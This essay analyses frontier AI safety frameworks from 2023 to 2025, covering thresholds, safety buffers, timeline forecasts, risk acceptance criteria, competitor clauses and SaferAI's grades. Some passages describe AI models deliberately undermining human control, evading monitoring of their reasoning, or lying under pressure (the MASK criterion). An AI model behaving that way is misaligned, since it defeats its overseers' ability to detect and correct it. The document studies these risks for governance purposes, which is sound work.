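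The example leaves out improvements after training. Anthropic informally estimated in 2024 that these amounted to a factor of 3 a year, or about 1.3 in three months. Combined with a fourfold increase in training, the total is 4 × 1.3 = 5.2, which is within a sixfold buffer. Over six months the factor is about 1.7 and the total is 6.8, which exceeds the buffer.

### Anthropic's review of its first year

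When Anthropic published version 2.0 in October 2024, it reviewed how well it had followed version 1.0. It found a few shortfalls and judged that all of them posed minimal risk.

The most important one concerned the sixfold buffer, which Anthropic had not explicitly designed its tests to establish in one domain it did not name. The company added that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

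It was hard to show that a test triggers at one sixth of the dangerous level. A company has to know where that level is, and no model had reached it yet. The company also has to predict how performance will change over a sixfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic argued that the risk was small because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but conceded that it might need quantitative predictions in future.

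Some tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, which are ways of getting a model to show its full ability. Anthropic's examples were chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason step by step, and "best-of-N", which takes the best of several attempts. Such omissions can matter a great deal. If a model succeeds at a task 20 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is

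1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89.

The same model could look mediocre or highly capable, depending on how testers count. Anthropic thought it probably had not underestimated its models by much.

The company completed its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline and said the delay had allowed better elicitation. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A three-day delay is a weak reason to double the interval, although careful testing twice a year may well be more useful than rushed testing every quarter.

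Version 2.0 replaced the fixed buffer with a judgement. Staff had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible ways of improving it after training. They also had to leave "headroom" in case somebody stole or fine-tuned the model in the following months, although Anthropic admitted that these effects were very difficult to estimate. If a model was just below a threshold, the company could allow less than the usual fourfold increase before the next test.

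Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this review, since outsiders could hardly have discovered the problems themselves. But Anthropic's sixfold buffer was one of the few precise figures in any early framework, and within about a year of introducing it, the company found that it couldn't measure the buffer.

### What the buffers left out

The Code's safety margin must account for three uncertainties: the risk may change, the assessment may be wrong, and the safeguards may fail. The early buffers mainly allowed for changes in risk, and only for those caused by a model becoming more capable between tests. They did not cover changes in the outside world, such as more people wanting to build a weapon.

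All three companies knew that their tests might underestimate a model's capabilities. OpenAI tested versions that it had fine-tuned for misuse, Anthropic tested models without their safety training, and Google DeepMind was working on better elicitation. These steps reduce the error, but none of the companies specified an allowance for the remaining error.

Anthropic's buffer left little room for elicitation errors. Suppose that, in the earlier example, poor elicitation makes a model appear to be at 100 units when it is really at 150. After a fourfold increase, it is at 600 units when the next test is due, and the error has used up the spare factor of 1.5. Version 1.0 included a procedure for responding if such a mistake was discovered after release. Anthropic would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious danger, but it expected the buffer to make a full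 withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

The buffers did not allow for safeguard failure. They measured how far a model was below a threshold, so they no longer applied once the model had crossed it and the company was relying on filters. Anthropic did require several layers of defence and quick repairs when one failed. These requirements make failure less likely, but they don't add a margin for it when the company compares the remaining risk with a limit.

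The buffers of 2023 and 2024 roughly match the factor for better tools that the invented company used in the earlier biological example. The company's factor for new jailbreaks, the largest of its three, had no equivalent in those buffers.

The Code does not settle how large a safety buffer should be either. METR's template from August 2025 lists the same three uncertainties but suggests no figure for any of them. The Code states that "appropriate" measures will often have to be at least state of the art, but the state of the art for buffers in late 2024 was Anthropic's rough predictions.

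### Forecasts that stayed inside the companies

A buffer also gives a company a little time to prepare. At Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold annual growth, the effective compute of the leading models increases sixfold in about six months. Safeguards can take longer than that to build, so a company needs a forecast as well.

None of the three companies' early frameworks included a timeline estimate of the kind the Code requires. The closest was a remark in version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that its ASL-3 commitments on security and deployment might become relevant "in the next year or two", meaning between September 2024 and September 2025. Anthropic gave no probability or reasoning, and did not make separate estimates for weapons and autonomy.

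Anthropic also promised to forecast each model's abilities before training it, including how likely it was to reach the next safety level. These forecasts were for executives and the board, and Anthropic stressed that they were "not hard commitments". In version 2.0, Anthropic asked its staff for informal forecasts of how much test results would improve before the next full round of testing. It hoped to make these forecasts reliable enough to use in judgements about risk, which implies they weren't yet.

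Forecasts had a much larger role in OpenAI's beta framework. The company planned an internal "preparedness roadmap" so that it could build safeguards in time. Its rules on security, deployment and further development applied when a model reached a risk level or when the company forecast that it would. In one hypothetical scenario, staff discover a much better prompting technique and project that a model will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then stops training the model until it has sufficient mitigations.

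OpenAI went further than the Code by making forecasts trigger safeguards. The Code requires a timeline estimate but does not tie particular safeguards to particular forecasts. However, OpenAI did not specify how likely or how close a high-risk model had to be before the rules applied. If it had forecast a 30 per cent chance of such a model within a year, it would have had no rule for what to do. The only dated forecast in the document was the six months in its fictional scenario.

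Google DeepMind left it to future work to forecast when models would reach its thresholds. It could have started in May 2024, because its researchers had published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* that March. The paper, which METR's template cites, has a section of expert forecasts.

### Two warnings in 2025

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both prepared for a biological threshold before they were sure that any of their models had reached it.

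In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding outline of the ASL-3 safeguards it was still building. The plan combined access controls, real-time filters on requests and answers, slower but more thorough monitoring, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, May 2025) reports that the company's latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed the safeguards, but that Anthropic had started putting them in place because it thought its next models were increasingly likely to need them.

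Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. It called this decision "precautionary and provisional" because it had not determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under the older ASL-2 Standard.

In the discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader was confused about the difference between a model that reaches ASL-3 and one that Anthropic treats as if it had. The difference exists because Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise, both in version 2.0 and in version 2.2, which was then in force. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic predicted that there might be a "substantial period" when models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company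 still couldn't rule out the risk.

This rule did much of what the sixfold buffer was supposed to do, and Anthropic didn't have to measure a distance to apply it. It also made some allowance for errors in the assessment, because doubt about a model counted in favour of stronger safeguards. It did not address how well those safeguards would work.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release of Opus 4, and narrowed the security standard the model had to meet. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. It now excluded any insider who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it meant the standard no longer required protection against the employees best placed to steal a model.

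In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. On 18 June, OpenAI warned in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach the High level, at which a model can help people with basic training create biological or chemical threats. Executives confirmed this in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), but OpenAI gave no date or probability.

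OpenAI said that its o3 model was still below the High level but already had early versions of the safeguards, including monitoring that blocks suspicious answers. The company released ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as possibly over the threshold, on 17 July, 29 days after the notice.

### What a published forecast would have added

Neither company published a timeline estimate, but both had safeguards ready when they needed them. Their staff evidently anticipated the threshold. Anthropic's vague remark from 2023 turned out to be right, since Opus 4 came out 20 months later. These cases suggest that forecasting was feasible months ahead, at least for biology, and that the companies didn't need to publish forecasts to prepare their own safeguards.

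Outsiders would have gained more from a forecast with probabilities and dates, because a notice about "upcoming" models is almost impossible to prove wrong. If OpenAI had instead written in June that it saw a 10 per cent chance of a High model within one month, 50 per cent within four and 90 per cent within twelve, the release of ChatGPT Agent after 29 days would have been a surprise by the company's own estimate. One such surprise would prove little, but after several, readers would know to expect new abilities sooner than OpenAI predicts.

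A forecast with probabilities also lets people estimate the chance that safeguards will be late. If a company needs seven months to build them and sees a 10 per cent chance of reaching the next tier within six, there is at least a 10 per cent chance that the model will reach that tier before the safeguards are ready. The company's board or a regulator could decide in advance whether to speed up the safeguards or hold back the model.

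The public has to prepare too. In its June notice, OpenAI called for better screening of synthetic DNA orders and earlier detection of new pathogens, which governments and laboratories can't build in 29 days. A published estimate from 2024, even one with a two-year range, would have given them a better reason to start.

### Error, secrecy and gaming

To schedule work on safeguards, companies already have to guess when they'll need them. These timeline estimates may often be wrong, since new training methods can arrive suddenly, as in OpenAI's scenario about a prompting technique, but companies can express this uncertainty by giving a range.

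Vague thresholds are a more serious problem. Anthropic couldn't tell whether Opus 4 had crossed its threshold even after testing the model, so nobody could have scored a forecast of when the threshold would be crossed. A company could instead forecast when it will first apply the next tier's safeguards, which is easy to observe.

Publishing forecasts can also reveal commercial secrets. If a company forecasts that it will probably exceed its current tier by March, competitors learn roughly when to expect its next major model and how good it might be. This is a decent argument against publishing exact dates, but not against giving them to a regulator, which the Code requires. According to CADE Project's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a taskforce of companies that signed the Code later discussed combining their estimates into a view of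 the whole industry. Combined estimates would hide individual release plans, but they would also make it impossible to check whether a particular company's safeguards will be ready in time.

Companies can game their forecasts, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Under OpenAI's beta framework, a forecast that a model would reach the critical level could have stopped its training, which gave staff a reason to forecast a later date or none at all. A company may also be tempted to forecast an earlier date, because a warning that its next model will be dangerously capable is good advertising. If a company forecasts when it will apply new safeguards, it can make the forecast come true by classifying a model early or late.

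If the company instead forecast scores on a fixed test run by an outside organisation, it would lose most of this control. It would then have to explain in advance which score corresponds to the next tier, and Anthropic's trouble with its buffer suggests that this is hard to do well.

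## The rewritten frameworks of 2025

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic rewrote their frameworks in 2025, and Meta and xAI published their first ones. Most of these came out while experts were still drafting the Code. After the Code was published, xAI released its final version in August and Google DeepMind released its third in September.

All of these companies except xAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes two thresholds that developers use in sequence. An "enabling capability threshold" is the point at which a model could enable extreme harm without safeguards. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" then determines whether the developer may go ahead with such a model once safeguards are in place, so it is an acceptance criterion under another name. In 2025, the companies put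 a lot of work into the first threshold, and their treatment of the second varied much more.

### OpenAI drops its limit on post-mitigation scores

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, addresses "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In 2023, OpenAI gave the same economic figure but referred only to harm to "many individuals". A risk tolerance requires both a severity and a probability, and the new definition specifies only the severity.

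OpenAI kept only the top two of its four levels. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no precedent. In shortened form, the thresholds are these:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or does the full engineering or synthesis without people |
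| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher of 2024 a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or speeds up progress fivefold over 2024 for several months |

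To get on this list, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to bring about with older tools, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI based these five conditions partly on Meta's. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replication to a list of "research categories", which have no thresholds yet. It decided that persuasion didn't meet the conditions and removed it, which left OpenAI with no threshold for manipulation, one of the Code's four specified risks, three months before the Code came out.

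The rule for releasing a model changed even more. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation score, measured with safeguards on, was medium or below. Version 2 drops that score. Before release, a model that reaches High for weapons or cyberattacks needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be enough, which it had not done for any category.

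In its change log, OpenAI calls its old method of rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed". As explained earlier, such retests work badly for restrictions on who may use a model. Under version 2, staff list the ways a model could lead to severe harm, choose safeguards against each, and set an "efficacy threshold" for every safeguard. They can argue that users won't get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people can use the model. The evidence might include how quickly the company fixes a new jailbreak, or how many accounts a red-teamer can open without detection. A Safeguards Report then assesses the residual risk.

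This is a better way to study residual risk and is closer to what the Code requires, but it is a weaker decision rule. The chief executive or a designee still makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks", and OpenAI did not publish the efficacy thresholds or say how small a "sufficiently" minimised risk has to be. The announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised "stronger requirements" for what "sufficiently" minimising a risk means in practice. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, replied that the phrase "doesn't really say anything", since it would fit any level of dangerous capability.

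In the earlier pathogen example, a model helps people with basic training make a known pathogen, and a filter lets determined users through either half the time or one time in 200. Such a model counts as High. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, an outsider who knew the model's score with the filter on could tell whether the rule allowed its release. Under the 2025 framework, an outsider who knew everything about the filter still could not tell, unless the filter was obviously bad. OpenAI had replaced an explicit criterion that had little justification with an implicit one.

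OpenAI said it removed the low and medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. That description is odd because the medium level had marked the limit for release, although OpenAI could have expressed the same limit as "below High". Another LessWrong post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, defended the lower levels as a scale that helped people think about how dangerous a model was and whether medium was really safe.

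### Anthropic's new thresholds

Anthropic changed its framework less. Version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 31 March 2025, added a threshold called CBRN-4 above the existing one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches CBRN-4 if a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists could use it to approximate the abilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

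The 2024 version had a single threshold for AI research, which a model could reach in either of two ways. Anthropic made these into separate thresholds with different requirements:

| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Protection of the weights against non-state attackers, and an argument that the company has reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels |
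| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress, by fitting about two years of growth in effective compute into one | At least protection of the weights against states, and probably a similar argument |

The split was an improvement, because automating one junior job is much less alarming than doubling the pace of the whole field. Anthropic also began to require an argument about misaligned goals at the lower threshold, where it had previously only expected to need one. The argument had to show that the risks were "acceptable", which Anthropic still hadn't defined.

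The higher thresholds gave Anthropic tiers that its models had not yet reached, as the Code would soon require. But Anthropic had mostly not specified the safeguards for the highest tiers. For CBRN-4, it wrote only that it expected to require its ASL-4 standards, which it promised to describe before it trained or deployed a model that reached the threshold.

In the same update, Anthropic dropped its 2023 commitment to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and to do the same for later levels. It argued that dangerous abilities don't come in neat levels, and that it made more sense to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This is reasonable, but it allows the company to write the next rule when it already has a good idea of what its next model can do, which is when motivated reasoning is most tempting. Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections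 about seven weeks after the update.

In version 2.2, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered theft by the best-placed employees. It explained why it accepted the remaining risk, which developers rarely do. For weapons, Anthropic was mainly worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that relatively few employees might be able to steal a model. This reasoning leaves out how bad a single theft could be, since an employee who put the weights online would give everyone access to a model without safeguards. Anthropic may have been right that the risk was small, but it gave no estimate of the risk and stated no limit to compare an estimate with.

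### Google DeepMind's "risk acceptance criteria"

Google DeepMind published version 2 of its framework on 4 February 2025. Besides the recommended security levels, this version added deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control (Google DeepMind, 2025). *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), an Effective Altruism Forum post, still described the framework as mostly about misuse.

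Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced version 3 on 22 September, some ten weeks after the Code. It is the first of the three companies' frameworks with a section on risk acceptance criteria, and they come to this:

| What the assessment finds | When Google DeepMind accepts the risk |
|---|---|
| The model has reached no critical level | Always, as far as severe risks are concerned |
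| It has reached a level for misuse (CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation) | If, for example, safeguards have brought the risk to an "appropriate level" before external release, and the weights have the recommended security or other security that the company considers adequate |
| It has reached a level for AI research | The same, except that the safeguards must also be ready before large-scale internal use |
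| It has reached a level for misalignment | No criterion |

The first row is a proper criterion. Google DeepMind states it without qualification, and reasons that a model below every level shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. The criterion also addresses the complaint that the 2024 framework didn't link abilities to decisions.

The second and third rows are much looser. "If, for example" means that the conditions are illustrations, so the company could accept a model on other grounds. Even in the illustrations, security can fall short of the recommended level if it matches what other developers use for similar models, or if the company decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Safeguards are adequate if they reduce the increase in the likelihood of severe harm "to an acceptable level", but a criterion should define what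 level is acceptable.

Google DeepMind describes how it would reach this judgement. Its staff write a safety case covering how well the safeguards resist attack, how widely the company will release the model, and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones. They also consider whether the model may become more capable after the assessment and whether people could get around the safeguards. These last two are among the three uncertainties that the Code's safety margin has to cover, but the company doesn't set a margin based on them. The incident target from 2024, which could have become the clearest criterion, no longer appears.

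Google DeepMind now defines its thresholds more in terms of risk. In 2024, a model reached the biology level for amateurs if it significantly helped a non-expert develop a known threat. In version 3, a model reaches the CBRN level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm combines probability and severity, so the new threshold better describes what people should worry about, but it is harder to test. A laboratory trial can measure whether a novice succeeds more often, but not how many novices would attack anyone, and Google DeepMind puts no figure on "severe".

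Version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework now has only one CBRN level. The company thought Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might already have reached it. If so, version 3 lacked a tier that the model had not yet reached, which Measure 4.1 of the Code requires. The published text also has no timeline estimate.

For misalignment, Google DeepMind describes two levels. At the first, a model has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without extra safeguards, the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. At the second, the company still can't rule this out even when people monitor the model's written reasoning. The company calls both levels exploratory and declines to set acceptance criteria for them.

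Nobody knows what would make a model that reaches a misalignment level acceptable. But loss of control is one of the Code's four specified risks, and Measure 4.1 has no exemption for immature science for those risks. The AI research levels cover part of the risk, because the company set them partly out of concern that models that reach them could undermine human control. A model could still reach a misalignment level without reaching an AI research level, and the framework would then have no rule for deciding whether to release it.

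### Meta's catastrophic outcomes

Meta (2025) starts with the harm, whereas most developers start with an ability and ask what harm it could lead to. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from 3 February 2025, lists six catastrophic outcomes. Three concern cyberattacks: a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company, automated discovery and exploitation of critical flaws in popular software, and widespread economic damage from automated scams. The other three concern chemical and biological weapons, and range from the spread of known medium-impact weapons among less skilled people to the development of novel biological weapons by experts.

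For each outcome, Meta describes one or more "threat scenarios", which are essential parts of the path to it. One example is a small group of unskilled people consistently carrying out complex laboratory protocols. Meta then sorts models into three levels:

- **Critical:** the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta can't mitigate this for the planned form of release. Meta stops development.
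- **High:** the model provides significant help towards a scenario but doesn't make it possible. Meta doesn't release it, and adds safeguards to bring it down to moderate.
- **Moderate:** the model provides no significant help. Meta may release it.

This is an explicit rule for going ahead, much like the one OpenAI abandoned two months later. It is also easier to justify, because every level refers to a harm Meta wants to prevent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) makes the same point in favour of outcome-based thresholds, but still presents ordinary capability thresholds as a compelling compromise because they are easier to measure than risk.

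Meta writes in a footnote that the science of evaluation can't yet provide definitive figures for how much a model helps, so senior staff decide what counts as "significant". Its framework leaves out loss of control and nuclear and radiological weapons.

Two features make the rule more flexible than it looks. The first is a loop in the procedure for critical models. If a model makes a scenario possible, Meta pauses development and checks whether other barriers to the catastrophe remain. If any do, Meta adds them to the framework as new scenarios and reassesses the model, which can then drop to high. For example, if a model could guide amateurs through every laboratory step but they would still struggle to spread the pathogen, Meta would add spreading as a scenario, and the model would no longer be critical. This reasoning is sound if the barrier is real, but Meta would be rewriting its criterion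 after seeing the model, under pressure to find a barrier. Meta could still not release the model until safeguards brought its risk down to moderate.

Meta's definition also includes the word "uniquely", so a model is critical only if the scenario would not happen without that particular model. If a competitor's model can do the same thing, neither model is critical, however dangerous both are. In its later *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta asks instead whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario.

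Meta's practice of publishing weights also limits how it can use safeguards. A filter on Meta's servers has no effect on a downloaded copy, so neither filter would justify a full release in the pathogen case. The framework can account for this because Meta assesses each model for its planned form of release.

### xAI's numerical limits

xAI came closest to a rule that anyone could check with a calculator. On 20 February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft Risk Management Framework with a table of benchmarks and limits. Each limit was a placeholder, "X%", followed by an example. These were some of them:

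| Benchmark | Example limit | Score for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Practical virology questions (VCT) | 15% | 22.1% for expert virologists, 35.4% for the best language models of January 2025 |
| Multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology (WMDP-Bio) | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols (BioLP-bench) | 20% | 38.4% for experts |
| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 30% | 35% for the leading model of 2024 |

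xAI wrote that it would consider the safeguards on Grok, its family of models, adequate only if the benchmark scores stayed within the limits. With the example figures, this would have been a strict rule. Any new model that scored as well as the best models of the time would have failed on virology unless its safeguards kept it from showing what it knew. The draft had weaknesses too. It covered only future models that xAI hadn't started developing, and it allowed for releasing a model over a limit if the expected benefits outweighed the risks. xAI also gave no argument connecting a score of 15 per cent to any amount of harm.

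xAI promised an update within three months and took six. In the final text, dated 20 August, xAI (2025) dropped the table of limits and the sentence about adequate safeguards. It kept most of the benchmarks as measurements with no pass mark. It did not give up numbers altogether, however. Under the name "risk acceptance criteria", the final text has two conditions for deployment:

- the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on an internal test that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation;
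- the model must be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

Both have the form of acceptance criteria. They apply to the model with its safeguards on, they have a pass mark, and an outsider with the results could check the decision. None of the other four companies published anything as precise in 2025.

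It is much less clear what the first criterion limits. Suppose that a would-be attacker needs one restricted answer and can keep rephrasing the question, with a 1-in-20 chance each time. After 14 independent tries, the chance of getting the answer is

1 − (19/20)^14 ≈ 0.51.

An attacker who needs dozens of different answers would have a harder time, and xAI could ban users who keep asking. So the same answer rate could correspond to a very low or a fairly high risk. xAI says it focuses on requests that could lead to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't say how the figure of 1 in 20 relates to the chance of such an event.

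The second criterion has a more basic problem. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". Lying under pressure is undesirable, but the test doesn't show whether a model would try to escape human control or could succeed. The limit is also lax, since a model that lied in 49 per cent of cases would pass.

xAI soon had to apply its criteria, to a coding model called Grok Code Fast 1. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the company's explanation that the MASK results "do not currently pose serious concerns" because people would use the model mainly for programming. As the post points out, the criterion has no exception for coding models. xAI also didn't report whether the model had met the limit of 1 in 20. Precise wording did what it is supposed to do here, because outsiders could see that the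 company was making an exception. It did not stop the release.

For other risks, xAI relied on judgement. It described the nuclear and radiological risk from its models as generally "acceptable" without giving a criterion. For cyberattacks, it depended on training its models to refuse requests, because outside tests had found the models less capable than human professionals. On 31 December, xAI (2025) issued a successor, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, which still focuses on malicious use and loss of control.

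### Adjusting safeguards to competitors

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic reserved the right to weaken their safeguards if a competitor went ahead without comparable ones. They reasoned that a person who wants to build a weapon will use whichever model is easiest to misuse. If a model with no safeguards is already available, strict filters on another model protect almost nobody while still inconveniencing legitimate biologists.

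Anthropic kept its footnote of 2024 in version 2.2. The company would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation, but the footnote contains no limit on how far it could lower its safeguards. (In version 3, from February 2026, Anthropic gave competitors an appendix of their own.)

OpenAI introduced its clause in April 2025 and attached more conditions. It must first rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own safeguards only if doing so doesn't "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", if it announces the change, and if it keeps them more protective than the competitor's.

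Version 3 of Google DeepMind's framework includes other companies' models among the ordinary considerations in deciding whether a risk is acceptable, so competitors can influence any release without a special clause or an announcement. At Meta, as explained above, competitors could affect whether a model counted as critical in the first place.

A rule such as "if a competitor does X, we may do Y" can still be a criterion, because the definition requires only that the developer fixes the rule in advance and that people can check a decision against it. OpenAI's clause partly meets these requirements, since outsiders could check whether OpenAI had announced a change and might be able to compare its safeguards with the competitor's. In its footnote, Anthropic explains when the ordinary criterion may stop applying, but not what would replace it.

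The condition that OpenAI must stay more protective than its competitor is weaker than it sounds. In the earlier filter case, 200 would-be attackers a year each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of success with unrestricted help. A developer whose filter lets 1 in 100 of them through causes an expected 0.0002 attacks a year, or one in 5,000 years. Now a competitor releases an equally capable model whose filter lets through half. The first developer relaxes its own filter to 1 in 3, which is still more protective. If attackers can try both models and their chances of getting past each filter are independent, the expected numbers are:

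| First developer's filter lets through | Share of attackers who get past at least one filter | Attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 − 1/2 × 99/100 = 0.505 | 0.0101 |
| 1 in 3 | 1 − 1/2 × 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 0.0133 |

The relaxed filter adds about 0.0032 attacks a year, 16 times the developer's original contribution. The relaxed filter adds nothing if everyone who beats the stricter filter also beats the weaker one. OpenAI's other condition, about overall risk, therefore matters most, and meeting it depends on whether an increase of nearly a third is "meaningful".

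These clauses also mean that the criterion limits only the risk that one company adds, and no longer the total risk that the public faces. The Frontier Model Forum calls the gradual escalation that can follow "risk creep", but it also points out that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones proceed. A company could address both concerns by allowing its criterion to loosen, but only up to a stated maximum level of risk that it would not exceed whatever its competitors do. None of these frameworks sets such a maximum.

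The argument about easily available substitutes works best for misuse, where an attacker needs only one model. It works badly for loss of control, because a model is no less likely to escape human control when a competitor's model might escape too, and the two risks add up. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless wrote their clauses to cover all their thresholds, including the ones for AI research.

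## How outside assessors graded the frameworks in late 2025

In December 2025, SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which it later revised. SaferAI graded the 2025 frameworks of all twelve companies that had kept their Seoul promise to publish one: the five discussed above, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, NAVER and Nvidia.

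SaferAI took its standard from the proposal by Campos and colleagues, in which a developer states a risk tolerance and derives measurable thresholds from it. It turned the proposal into 65 weighted criteria in four areas, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. A company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on each criterion, where 0 means the framework doesn't mention the matter, 50 means decent information with important gaps, and 100 means an exemplary treatment. Tentative wording such as "we may" earned a lower score than a firm commitment such as "we will".

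One researcher marked the first three areas and another marked governance. Two more then checked all 780 marks for consistency. SaferAI published the reasons for every mark, so readers can see where they disagree with SaferAI.

Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18:

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a risk tolerance (part of risk analysis) |
|---|---|---|---|
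| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 7% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 7% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 11% | 3% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| NAVER | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 3% |

SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best passage from any framework on each criterion. It would score 54 per cent overall and 75 per cent for governance, but only 23 per cent for risk tolerance, one percentage point above Meta's own score. Most companies could therefore improve their governance by copying competitors, but the existing frameworks contained almost nothing useful to copy on risk tolerance.

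SaferAI suggests that banks and nuclear operators have mature governance, while analyzing AI risk may require methods that don't exist yet. This is a good explanation for why companies can't estimate their risks well, but a weaker excuse for not stating a risk tolerance. A company can state the largest risk it would accept before it can measure how close it is to that limit.

### How OpenAI got 16 per cent for risk tolerance

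The score for setting a risk tolerance combines five criteria. Three concern the tolerance itself and together count for 80 per cent. The other two concern how the company arrived at it and count for 20 per cent. OpenAI's marks were these:

| Criterion | OpenAI's mark |
|---|---|
| States a tolerance for every risk, at least in words | 50% |
| Attaches probabilities to described scenarios, or is fully numerical | 10% |
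| Gives a number for both severity and probability | 0% |
| Consults the public or regulators about the tolerance | 0% |
| Justifies any departure from the norms of other industries | 0% |

The average of the first three marks is 20 per cent, and the average of the last two is zero, so the score is

0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 16 per cent.

OpenAI earned its 50 per cent mainly because its framework describes outcomes that OpenAI evidently considers unacceptable, such as a new pathogen that could kill millions of people. OpenAI also got credit for defining severe harm, but SaferAI withheld the remaining marks because OpenAI doesn't explicitly link this definition to its capability thresholds. The 10 per cent was for quantifying the harm, although OpenAI gives no probability for it.

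Risk tolerance makes up 35 per cent of the area on risk analysis, and that area is a quarter of the total. It therefore counts for

0.35 × 0.25 = 8.75 per cent

of the overall score. With a perfect tolerance, OpenAI's total would have risen only from 33 to about 41 per cent. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide to who has an acceptance criterion. Anthropic came first with 7 per cent for risk tolerance, because it did well on governance and on monitoring its models.

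The formula also makes "all companies scored below 25 per cent" sound worse than it is. A company that stated its tolerance flawlessly, but only in words, would get 100, 0 and 0 on the first three criteria, for a total of 27 per cent. A perfect process for choosing the tolerance would raise that to only 47 per cent. The Code accepts risk estimates in words, so the marks on the first criterion are more informative for anyone interested in it. Meta got 75 per cent, OpenAI and xAI 50, Anthropic 25 and Google DeepMind 10.

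### What earned marks as a tolerance

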